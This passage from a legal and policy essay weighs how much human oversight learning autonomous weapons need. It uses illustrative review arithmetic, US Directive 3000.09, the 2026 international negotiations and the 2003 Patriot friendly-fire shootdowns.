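Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, would also allow weapons that learn, but disputes the idea that riskier learning always calls for more human intervention. The law requires commanders to take constant care to spare civilians. Hua finds it far from clear that this duty demands any minimum level of human control, and would ask instead how predictably the weapon complies with the law. The weapon would have to meet at least the standard of "reasonable predictability" that the lawyer Alan Schuller has proposed. Beyond that, its designers would have to make compliance as likely as is feasible. This could hold weapons to a higher standard than soldiers, because more may be feasible for a machine than for a frightened person.

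Hua resists a compulsory override because the person might make things worse. In Hua's example, a weapon chooses a target whose destruction will kill ten civilians. The supervisor finds the choice strange, overrides it and picks a target that looks more obviously lawful, and more civilians die. (The article gives the second target fewer than ten deaths, which must be a slip, because it would reverse the point.) Another lawyer, Peter Margulies, takes a middle position. He would have the weapon request human review in risky places such as cities and let a person override it at any time, but nobody would have to intervene if the machine did the job as well as a person or better. Hua thinks that even allowing an override at any time could sometimes lead to more deaths.

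The example is possible, but Hua has little evidence that such weapons are coming. The main support is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and found moves that human players had overlooked. Go has fixed rules, and the program receives the result at the end of each game. A munition that hits the wrong lorry produces no such feedback for later munitions to use unless somebody investigates. AlphaGo Zero also learned in practice games before it faced its opponents, so it supports the case for systems that are trained and then frozen better than the case for learning in operation.

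Hua's practical proposal is more persuasive. Designers should test a learning weapon with different operators in each battlefield scenario, because some people will trust it too much and others will interfere when it makes a surprising but correct choice. Repeated reviews should also include the operators, because someone who learned to supervise version C at launch may misjudge it after it has changed.

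### Version C with limits on its learning

An armed force that wanted to use version C on these terms would have to decide how much the system may learn, when it must be reviewed again and what would make the force turn back. The figures below are illustrative.

Suppose the munition carries 1,000 reference pictures of civilian objects, such as lorries, buses, ambulances and airport radars. After each update, its software scores them all with the new parameters. At launch the highest score is 0.60, below the 0.95 that triggers an attack. Engineers have restricted the size of each update, and in their tests no single update raised a civilian picture's score by more than 0.02.

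The reviewers set the permitted range by deciding that no civilian picture may score above 0.80. They also put the attack threshold, the signal library, the search area and the time limit beyond the reach of the learning software. The review interval then follows from the test results:

(0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.02 = 10 updates

After the tenth update, the munition flies on with its classifier frozen until reviewers have examined it. Counting updates makes more sense than counting hours, because a munition that encounters no radars learns nothing, while one that encounters many could reach ten updates in minutes.

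A recall begins if a civilian picture scores above 0.80 or if a score rises by more than 0.02 in a single update. Such a rise triggers a recall even if every score is still low, because it shows that the reviewers based the interval on a false assumption. In either case the munition stops attacking, restores its launch parameters and flies to a recovery point, or disarms itself if it cannot get there. It does this without waiting for an order, since the enemy may have jammed the link. The reviewers also limit it to a two-hour flight over an area with no known civilian traffic, under an operator who sees the camera picture and can abort.

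With these limits, the lorry whose score had climbed from 0.40 to 0.96 could reach at most 0.60 after ten updates, provided the limit of 0.02 holds for that lorry. It may not hold, because engineers measured it on their own pictures, and a lorry with an unusual load, seen at dusk, may resemble none of them.

Repeated review is also hard to apply to a loitering munition, because the strike destroys it. Reviewers can examine only munitions that return without attacking, or parameters sent back by radio. The review before launch must therefore cover everything version C could learn in one flight, and the limit of ten updates is the main constraint on how much that is. Repeated review would suit a ship's defensive gun much better, because the gun stays in service and engineers can reach it between engagements.

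Ten small updates may also be too few to learn a new kind of netting, in which case the armed force has accepted extra risk for nothing. Retraining version B between missions would be slower, but people would know what they were launching. The case for version C is strongest where a delay of a day or two would make the weapon useless.

### Whether reviewers could keep up

The 2023 article acknowledges the practical difficulties. Each munition may learn different things, so an armed force that launches 200 copies of version C may soon have 200 different classifiers. If each flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the classifier outside its permitted range without triggering a recall, the chance that this happens at least once in 200 flights is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they would not be if the enemy used the same trick on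 every munition.

One remedy is to have weapons record what they have learned and alert users when a new review might be needed, and the article cites research on such systems. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, has proposed that learning systems come with a record of their design and training, to help operators anticipate new behaviour. Michael Meier, a lawyer, would require a weapon to stop and prompt its operator for instructions if it fails to perform as intended. These measures would reduce the number of weapons that reviewers need to examine, though automatic reports would cover only the changes that designers knew to look for.

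Reviewers may also be unable to reach the front or work fast enough once there. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army lawyers, McKee and Colclough, describe a scenario from a May 2025 symposium. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks. The other side may have to update its software within hours to remain effective. But one central office conducts most of the US Army's legal reviews, and a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the earlier approval. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot possibly keep pace with the kind of innovation seen in Ukraine.

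They suggest that lawyers in combat units carry out preliminary reviews, that headquarters approve a basic system and let regional commands review later modifications, or that a central board fast-track urgent cases, perhaps using AI to sort them. They also want the Army to define when retraining an approved weapon on new enemy tactics requires a new review. These proposals cover changes that people make deliberately. If lawyers struggle to keep up with those, they are unlikely to keep up with a weapon that changes itself several times an hour, unless they have approved a range of changes in advance. Buchan adds that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI in the field, so moving reviews closer to the front could make them faster but worse.

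Many states may not conduct reviews. Additional Protocol I has more than 170 parties, but Buchan cites a 2019 figure that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Others may do so in secret, and even the known reviews are often classified. This seems to me the most serious objection to the approach as an international rule. A treaty that allowed learning on condition of strict review would extend that permission to every state, but outsiders could rarely tell which states had met the condition. A complete ban would at least give them a clearer standard to invoke against a state that used such a weapon.

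Supporters of reviews hope openness will help. France has proposed that states exchange information on their procedures and agree on best practices, and Australia and Israel have described theirs to the Group of Governmental Experts. Australia's 2024 guide says the country will continue to review autonomous weapons while they are in service. But a published procedure does not show that anyone has applied it rigorously to a particular weapon.

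Finally, the reviewers may get no usable explanation of why a classifier behaves as it does. A weapon may distinguish soldiers from civilians very well in tests, but Buchan warns that without a sound technical explanation this may be "more luck than judgement". The US Department of Defense has funded research into software that gives reasons for its outputs. Hua points out that these reasons take time to produce and read, and that they are usually simplified, so they may leave out something vital. Reviewers working between missions have more time than an operator during an attack, but they too may receive an incomplete explanation that is easy to follow.

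Buchan would make the technical experts responsible for satisfying the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control. If those conditions are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to refuse approval.

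## The case for leaving the form of oversight to those who deploy the weapon

Bans and repeated reviews would both impose extra rules on weapons because they learn. A more permissive view is that IHL is neutral about technology. Its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not mention software, and none expressly requires anyone to watch a weapon continuously. On this view, the law requires lawful results and sound judgement by the people who plan and order attacks, but lets them decide how closely to supervise a weapon, whether or not it learns.

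### Why leave the choice to commanders?

Much of the argument concerns when the legal judgement happens. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so judging it falls mainly to whoever decides to launch. A supervisor may later learn something that calls for cancelling the attack, but the law requires only feasible precautions. A crew defending an air base can run a cable to its gun and watch every engagement, whereas a munition circling far behind enemy lines may have no reliable link to a supervisor. A uniform rule on supervision would either require too little of the crew or forbid the munition.

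The ICRC also places the main judgement before activation, but it wants a treaty to ban unpredictable weapons. Defenders of the permissive view think existing law is enough, because a commander who cannot reasonably foresee what a munition will hit already cannot lawfully launch it, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

Compulsory supervision can also give the enemy a way to defeat the weapon. If a munition must abort when it loses its data link, the enemy can protect a targeted radar with a cheap jammer. If the munition may continue without the link, the commander has to plan for an unsupervised attack anyway. Limits on the area and duration of a mission do not depend on a radio link.

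A more ambitious claim is that autonomy can improve compliance. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast has a few seconds to decide and may shoot a family out of fear. A machine can let the car come closer, because the force loses only equipment if the driver is an attacker. Russia made a general claim of this kind in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harmful effects of the kind IHL addresses, but he offered no figures.

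A frightened soldier is also a poor benchmark for a radar hunter, which would more often replace a missile strike that a targeting staff had planned. A machine can have good sensors and be free of fear without learning in operation, so the argument supports the frozen version B at least as well as version C.

### When a supervisor makes things worse

Hua's example of a supervisor who overrides a good choice and causes more deaths is part of a wider argument that a required human may add errors. A rough calculation shows when this would happen. Let *e* be the share of a weapon's strikes that would hit the wrong thing, *c* the share of those mistakes that a supervisor catches, and *v* the share of correct strikes that the supervisor wrongly stops. Suppose the force replaces each wrongly stopped strike with some other attack, which has a chance *r* of hitting the wrong thing. Supervision then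 reduces mistaken strikes if

*c* × *e* > *v* × (1 − *e*) × *r*

In an invented example, 100 out of 10,000 strikes would be mistakes (*e* = 0.01). The supervisor catches 60 of them (*c* = 0.6) but also stops about 500 correct strikes (*v* = 0.05). If one in ten of the attacks that replace those correct strikes goes wrong, they cause about 50 mistakes, and supervision is just worth having. If one in five goes wrong, they cause about 100, and the force would have done better without a supervisor.

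The right answer therefore depends on the weapon, the operators and the alternatives, which is a reason to let the people who know these things decide. Experiments on operators can help estimate *c* and *v*. Tests of versions A and B can give some idea of *e*, at least for the conditions tested.

With version C, *e* can change during the flight. If the classifier drifts until 300 strikes in 10,000 would be mistakes, the same supervisor prevents 180 mistakes and causes about 100, even in the less favourable case. A commander's decision to leave the supervisor out could therefore be right at launch but wrong two hours later. So the permissive argument, applied consistently, gives a reason to watch version C more closely. This follows from the commander knowing less about the weapon, whether or not the law singles out learning.

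### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense has a detailed, permissive policy, Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate" and has no general requirement that a person approve or watch each attack. People can exercise this judgement when planning a mission as well as when operating the weapon.

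The directive does constrain the design. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Trained operators need clear information about its status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But the directive requires acceptable risk rather than the lowest possible risk. According to its glossary, minimising failures does not mean avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets".

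Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before the armed forces field it. The second panel checks the test results, the training and the legal review, and confirms that someone will monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs and use. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

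Weapons exempt from the senior review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking only equipment, such as incoming missiles. These exemptions depend on what the weapon is for and who supervises it, not on whether it learns. Version A needs the review if it flies without approval for each target, because it hunts for radars and does not defend anything. Version C would not need the review if an operator had to select every target and the munition had no autonomous mode. A ship's supervised gun would also be exempt, even if its classifier kept learning, provided it fired only to defend the ship against incoming missiles. All of these weapons would still need testing and a legal review.

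### When the software changes

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are large enough to take it outside the original approval. Smaller changes require new tests to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, testers may have to examine how the weapon behaves in it. Before fielding the weapon, the department must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

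Retraining version B between missions fits this scheme well, because officials can decide whether each newly tested version still falls within the approval.

Version C fits the directive badly, and the directive has no separate rule for learning in operation. If every update in flight counts as a change to the system, someone would have to test each one, which is impossible over enemy territory. A more workable reading is that officials can approve a range of learned behaviour in advance and require a new review if the weapon's behaviour falls outside it. Advocates of stricter oversight propose a similar forward-looking legal review. On either reading, version C would be much harder to approve than version A, even though the policy is formally neutral about learning.

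### The pending revision

The department first issued the directive in 2012. As of March 2026, the latest update was from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which provides research to the US Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Public reports don't make clear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy.

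The memorandum gives some indication of what a revision might contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That sounds like supervision, but the definition does not specify when the correction must come, so a force that grounded its remaining munitions after one had hit a bus would arguably have taken corrective action. The requirement covers all AI technologies that national security agencies adopt, whether or not their parameters are frozen.

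US targeting doctrine has also moved towards supervision instead of approval. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a version approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice, but together they suggest that "appropriate" human judgement may come to mean less than it does now.

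Another open question is what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, argues for treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If version B's classifier ran on a server and sent a list of radars to an operator, who approved them one by one for ordinary missiles, each missile would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, even though the classifier had found every target. Under CSIS's proposal, the rules for weapons would apply to the classifier itself. Just Security's article favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite of the directive, arguing that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

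### Russia and the 2026 text

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible international instrument. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. According to the United Nations transcript, the Russian delegate said human control was important for compliance with international humanitarian law and states should decide the specific forms and methods of that control.

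Russia therefore accepts that control matters but objects to others defining it. Austria warned at the same meeting that many differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. This objection is strong because a state can hardly break a rule whose content it chooses. If one government counts a mission timer as human control and another insists on a live supervisor, both can claim to comply. A supporter of the Russian position could reply that IHL already leaves a great deal to national judgement, including what is feasible. But when states disagree about feasibility, they can at least appeal to a common rule.

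The United States appears to have taken a similar line in the final negotiations. *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the Ukrainian agency UNN's summary of a Washington Post report, reports that the two delegations secured the removal of requirements that weapons operate "predictably" and "reliably", and of a provision requiring a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike. The account is second-hand, but it fits a complaint by Austria's delegate, who said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, though he did not name the delegations.

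The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the outcome more favourably. He said that the agreed elements still require human judgement and control, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. The change of wording could matter most for weapons that learn, because an engineer may understand how version C learns and still be unable to predict what it will attack after ten updates.

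### Accountability and judgements of value

Critics of the permissive view also object that it leaves nobody clearly accountable. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 directive had not radically changed the 2012 policy, and called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns about autonomous weapons.

Suppose the radar hunter strikes a school bus. The operator never selected the bus, the commander relied on an approved weapon, the officials who approved it relied on tests, and the engineers built what the armed force ordered. Each may have acted reasonably. Supporters of the permissive view can answer that war has always involved honest mistakes, that a commander who launches recklessly can still face punishment, and that the state remains responsible for its armed forces. The directive also calls for people who authorise or operate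 these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

The strength of this answer depends partly on whether investigators can reconstruct what happened. With version A, they can look up which entry in the signal library matched. With version B, they can run the picture through the same classifier and get the same score, even if they cannot explain it. Version C's parameters at the moment of the strike may have been destroyed with the munition, unless it had sent them back by radio. The commander could also truthfully say that the classifier that chose the bus did not exist at launch. This last difficulty is specific to learning in operation, but it does not excuse the commander entirely, since someone can also answer for the decision to launch a weapon that will change.

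The objection about proportionality applies more widely. A machine may be able to count the people near a radar, but no sensor can measure how many civilian deaths the radar's destruction could justify, because that is a value judgement. Defenders of the permissive view reply that the commander makes this judgement at launch and builds it into the mission parameters, for instance by forbidding strikes within 300 metres of a building. That is reasonable for a short flight over an area the commander knows well. Over nine hours, however, headquarters may cancel the air raid that the radar threatened, which would remove the military advantage of destroying it, and none of the three munitions would detect the change.

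This is a reason to shorten the mission or keep a supervisor even for version A, whose rules never change. Learning makes the problem worse only if it alters what the munition attacks or how much harm the attack does, because the commander would then have weighed the wrong set of possible strikes.

### Do the deployer's own checks work?

Leaving oversight to the armed force requires some trust in internal checks that outsiders can see little of. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials have repeatedly declined to say which weapons have gone through the directive's senior review. Secrecy about particular weapons is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the reviews are.

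In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on a survey of officials responsible for ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including software that identifies targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, although the principles encourage this.

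The survey bears on version C because the case for letting an armed force use such a weapon assumes that somebody will notice when the weapon changes. However, the survey covers only ten projects, not all of them weapons and some at an early stage, and it is not evidence of unlawful attacks.

The office meant to help is also short of staff. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with AI to follow that plan. Meanwhile, the department wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and to build uncrewed systems at scale (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines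 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). More weapons and shorter deadlines would leave each reviewer with less time, unless the department also hires more reviewers.

### The dispute over suppliers' conditions

In 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wanted its contract to guarantee that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

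AP's account covers the dispute over who may set the limits, and includes no evidence from either side on how reliably such a model would choose targets. The dispute also did not depend on learning in operation, since a chatbot's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it runs. Hegseth's demand applies the permissive view to suppliers. Under that view, the law sets the limits and the armed force decides how to stay within them. The argument for Anthropic's condition is that a developer may know about weaknesses in a model that commanders would discover only in use. But the company does not know the mission, and its managers are not in the chain of command that answers for an attack.

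The June memorandum supports the government's position. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower, barring any company from having the ability to prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, to disable it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contractual promise not to use a model in certain weapons is different from a remote off switch, although officials could treat both as ways of preventing use.

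The restriction on modifications helps oversight because it gives officials a chance to test a new version before approving it. Without it, a supplier could load new parameters into version B without telling anyone, and the classifier that flew might not be the one the department had tested.

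## Whether fixed-rule weapons are as predictable as they seem

A fourth group would set the level of oversight by where people use a weapon, for how long, and how much harm it could do before anyone stopped it. This group would neither treat learning as a reason for extra rules nor leave the form of oversight to commanders. Under its approach, a fixed-rule gun beside a busy airport would need closer supervision than a learning gun defending a ship on an empty sea.

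In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) find that simple automated functions and more advanced autonomous ones cause similar problems for operators, because both make a system more complex. They propose a legal requirement that operators understand how the system picks targets, its weaknesses and the situation around them, and be able to question its output. This requirement would apply equally to learning and fixed-rule weapons. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whom they quote, argues that a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in more ways than anyone can test, so the risk of failure "can be reduced but never entirely eliminated". On that reasoning, the possible scale of an accident matters as well as its likelihood.

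Some simple arithmetic helps the case:

expected harm = *N* × *q* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of civilian objects the weapon encounters, *q* is the chance that it attacks any one of them, and *h* is the harm from each mistaken attack. The software mainly affects *q*, while the place and length of the mission largely determine *N* and *h*. For example, a learning weapon that attacks one in 1,000 of the civilian objects it encounters, but encounters only ten, would make 0.01 mistaken attacks on average. A fixed-rule weapon that attacks only one in 10,000, but encounters 1,000, would make 0.1.

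The ICRC could object that a commander needs to know *q* before launch, which is impossible if the weapon learns in operation. This objection is serious, but it favors fixed-rule weapons only if their *q* is known, and *q* also depends on the surroundings.

### Predicting the response and predicting the result

Predicting how a weapon will respond to a given input is different from predicting what will happen when people send it into an environment that can change. Fixed rules help a great deal with the first but little with the second.

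Version A, the radar hunter with a fixed signal library, will attack a listed radar even if an enemy crew has just moved it beside a hospital. Its engineers would have predicted this. But the attack may now be disproportionate, and the seeker can't detect that because the move changes nothing it measures.

The frozen version B has the same problem, and its response is also less predictable because nobody may know in advance how it will score an unfamiliar picture. Version C's response can also change in flight. Fixed rules therefore have an advantage, but only in making the weapon's response more predictable.

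At a meeting recorded in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), one expert explained that every autonomous weapon has a built-in model of the environment it can work in, and that it becomes unpredictable when that environment changes in unforeseen ways. Another imagined a ground robot that had strict limits on what it could attack but could choose any route, and that harmed civilians by driving through a village. A third expected mobile weapons to be much harder to predict than stationary ones because they encounter more varied surroundings.

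### Mines

An anti-personnel mine follows about the simplest rule a weapon can have, which is to explode when something presses on it hard enough. Engineers can test this easily, and the rule never changes. But a soldier, a farmer and a child can all press hard enough, so the victim is unpredictable even though the mine's response to pressure is almost perfectly predictable.

The uncertainty grows with time. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each day that a civilian steps on a particular mine, and nothing else sets it off first, the chance is about 3 per cent over a month and 97 per cent over ten years, by which time the war may be over. The ICRC observes that armed forces have used mines with far fewer restrictions than other autonomous weapons, with unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

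Some sea mines show how narrower rules can help. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR is tethered to the seabed and launches a torpedo when it detects a submarine whose sound matches a stored signature. A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that such signature libraries help keep civilian ships safe, and that states tell one another where they have laid mines. Some of these mines shut down after a set number of weeks, but others stay active for as long as the battery lasts, and nobody can communicate with them once they are in place. Another participant said that the number of civilian vehicles at sea is growing, including those used for scientific and industrial work. A mine's signature library may therefore become inadequate as the traffic around it changes.

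Mines support the fourth view because they show that a fixed rule can give civilians little protection. They also show a weakness in that view, since most states eventually found restrictions on anti-personnel mines inadequate and banned them. Limits on the circumstances of use work only if armed forces follow them and someone can still enforce them after the weapon is in place.

### Guns that defend ships and bases

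Close-in defences have a much better record. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and shoots at missiles approaching a warship. The US Navy wanted faster defences after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles in 1967, and Phalanx entered service about a decade later. According to Bode and Watts, manufacturers had produced more than 850 for over twenty states by 2017. A related system, C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), protects bases on land.

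A speaker at the ICRC meeting described how commanders use C-RAM. Its computer uses constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to work out where the gun may fire. Rounds that miss destroy themselves so they don't fall on people nearby. The commander decides when to activate the gun, oversees it while it is active and can switch it off at any time. Lawyers review the system periodically.

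Under this arrangement, people who know how C-RAM will respond to an incoming shell know most of what they need to know about the result. Few civilian objects fly like a mortar bomb, and the gun covers a small, familiar area of sky and is active only for limited periods.

The speaker said that nobody had reported any collateral damage from C-RAM in the previous eleven years. This is encouraging, but it is one speaker's account and covers only reported incidents. Participants asked whether such fast weapons leave enough time for human intervention and were told that C-RAM operates only for limited periods. This reply does not show that an operator could stop a particular burst of fire. The operator probably contributes more by choosing when the gun is active.

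Even these defences can mistake their targets. Another speaker said that Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets at short range, was almost 90 per cent effective but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats. Because people supervise almost all such systems, it is impossible to tell from their record how safe they would be without supervision.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

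Patriot is an American air defence system that fires missiles over much longer distances, through airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft may also use. Its radar tracks objects, and its software uses their flight profile, point of origin and compliance with airspace orders to classify them as aircraft or as different kinds of missile. The crew sees the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system can also send an aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. A friendly aircraft should reply automatically, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder.

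In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, once the crew has set the system to "ready", it can fire unless they stop it. Bode and Watts report that the United States used automatic mode to defend against ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is best treated as a fixed-rule system, because the British inquiry refers to its "classification criteria", which sounds much more like rules written by people. However, Bode and Watts write that the targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set", which suggests a learned system.

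The batteries' main job in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as version A does.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to the Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. A US Patriot battery classified it as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile. The battery's crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) signal, received no reply and had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to Scharre, a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. On this account, a person accepted the software's classification before the battery fired.

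Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, summarised the board of inquiry's findings for Parliament. The immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its rules of engagement for self-defence, but Caplin (2004) stressed that there was no single cause. One factor was the "wide classification criteria" for anti-radiation missiles (Caplin, quoted in The Register, 2004). The Tornado's flight met all of these criteria, which were based on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on the ones Iraq was known to have.

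The aircraft's IFF equipment had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the inquiry suspected a loss of power, although the Tornado's crew had thought the equipment was working. The inquiry also criticised the battery's firing doctrine and training, and noted that the battery was operating "autonomously", which here refers to its communications, not its firing mode. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the battery's inexperienced crew had no direct link to battalion headquarters. They therefore had little to check the icon against.

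US Central Command instead blamed the Tornado's IFF transponder, and its investigators found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, as the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted. Both accounts may be correct. If the crew did follow the procedures, that is evidence that the procedures were flawed.

On 25 March a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names him as Lieutenant Nathan White.

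Less is publicly known about why this happened. Bode and Watts quote a reporter who accompanied Patriot units and said that crews were seeing false tracks of incoming ballistic missiles, some of which matched nothing in the sky. If something similar happened with the F/A-18, the software may have applied its rules correctly to a false measurement. In that case, knowing the rules would not have been enough to predict even the first step of the accident.

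### The odds in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance for the Pentagon, found three main faults. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system performed very poorly. Patriot, surveillance aircraft and warships did not share information well enough, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq.

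Over thirty days, the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If *s* is the share of friendly flights that the system mistakes for missiles, and it detects all nine real ones, the chance that a reported missile is real is

9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *s*)

An error in only one flight in 4,500 would make half of the reports false. The batteries actually shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,000 or so flights, which sounds very reliable. But they made only eleven engagements in all, so about 18 per cent of their engagements hit friends. (The share of flights that the software misclassified may have been higher, because not every false classification led to a shot.)

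If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements, even under identical rules. This is good evidence for the fourth view, because an automatic mode that was reasonable in one setting was dangerous in another.

The automatic mode had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It still recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support this.

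Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that if Patriot could not tell aircraft from missiles, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. The coalition controlled the air, he said, so almost any aircraft in it was American or British. Tighter rules would probably have saved the Tornado, though perhaps not the F/A-18, because crews would still have had orders to shoot at ballistic missiles.

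None of the three deaths breached the rule of distinction in international humanitarian law, because that rule protects civilians, not friendly aircrews. But software that mistakes a fighter for a missile could also mistake an airliner for one. A correct display does not guarantee safety either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner even though their instruments showed its movement correctly.

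### Can people find and fix a bad rule?

Defenders of fixed rules can accept all this and still prefer them, because people can read and test a rule, one correction works for every unit, and a rule's failures tend to recur in recognisable ways. If an entry in version A's library also matches an airport radar, an engineer can delete the entry from every munition. Retraining version B to remove one error may introduce another, and copies of version C may each need a different correction.

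The Tornado inquiry partly supports this. Investigators could identify the criteria the aircraft had met and explain why they were too broad. Someone could have found the problem before the war by comparing the criteria with a list of Iraqi missiles.

But the best rule depends on the circumstances. If engineers describe a missile too narrowly, the software may miss one that flies slightly slower or approaches from an unusual angle. Wider criteria catch more missiles but also misidentify more aircraft as missiles. A crew under heavy attack may reasonably prefer that error to missing a missile, but a crew with many friendly aircraft nearby should not. So one correction may not suit every unit unless they all face similar conditions.

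Systems with identical rules also share any mistake in those rules. A bad library entry would affect every copy of version A, much as the fixed instructions of the NotPetya malware spread it far beyond its intended victims in 2017. Rules also become harder to inspect as they accumulate. Bode and Watts cite a figure of more than 3.5 million lines of code for Patriot's battle management. Each line may be readable, but no one can foresee every way the lines might interact with one another and with the system's surroundings.

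The Patriot record gives the least support to the claim about correction. Crews had reported close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and the IFF system had performed badly in many exercises. The Army also knew before 2003 that track classification was not completely reliable, but it kept promising that a technical fix was near. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. The failures were recognisable, but they recurred because nobody had fixed them.

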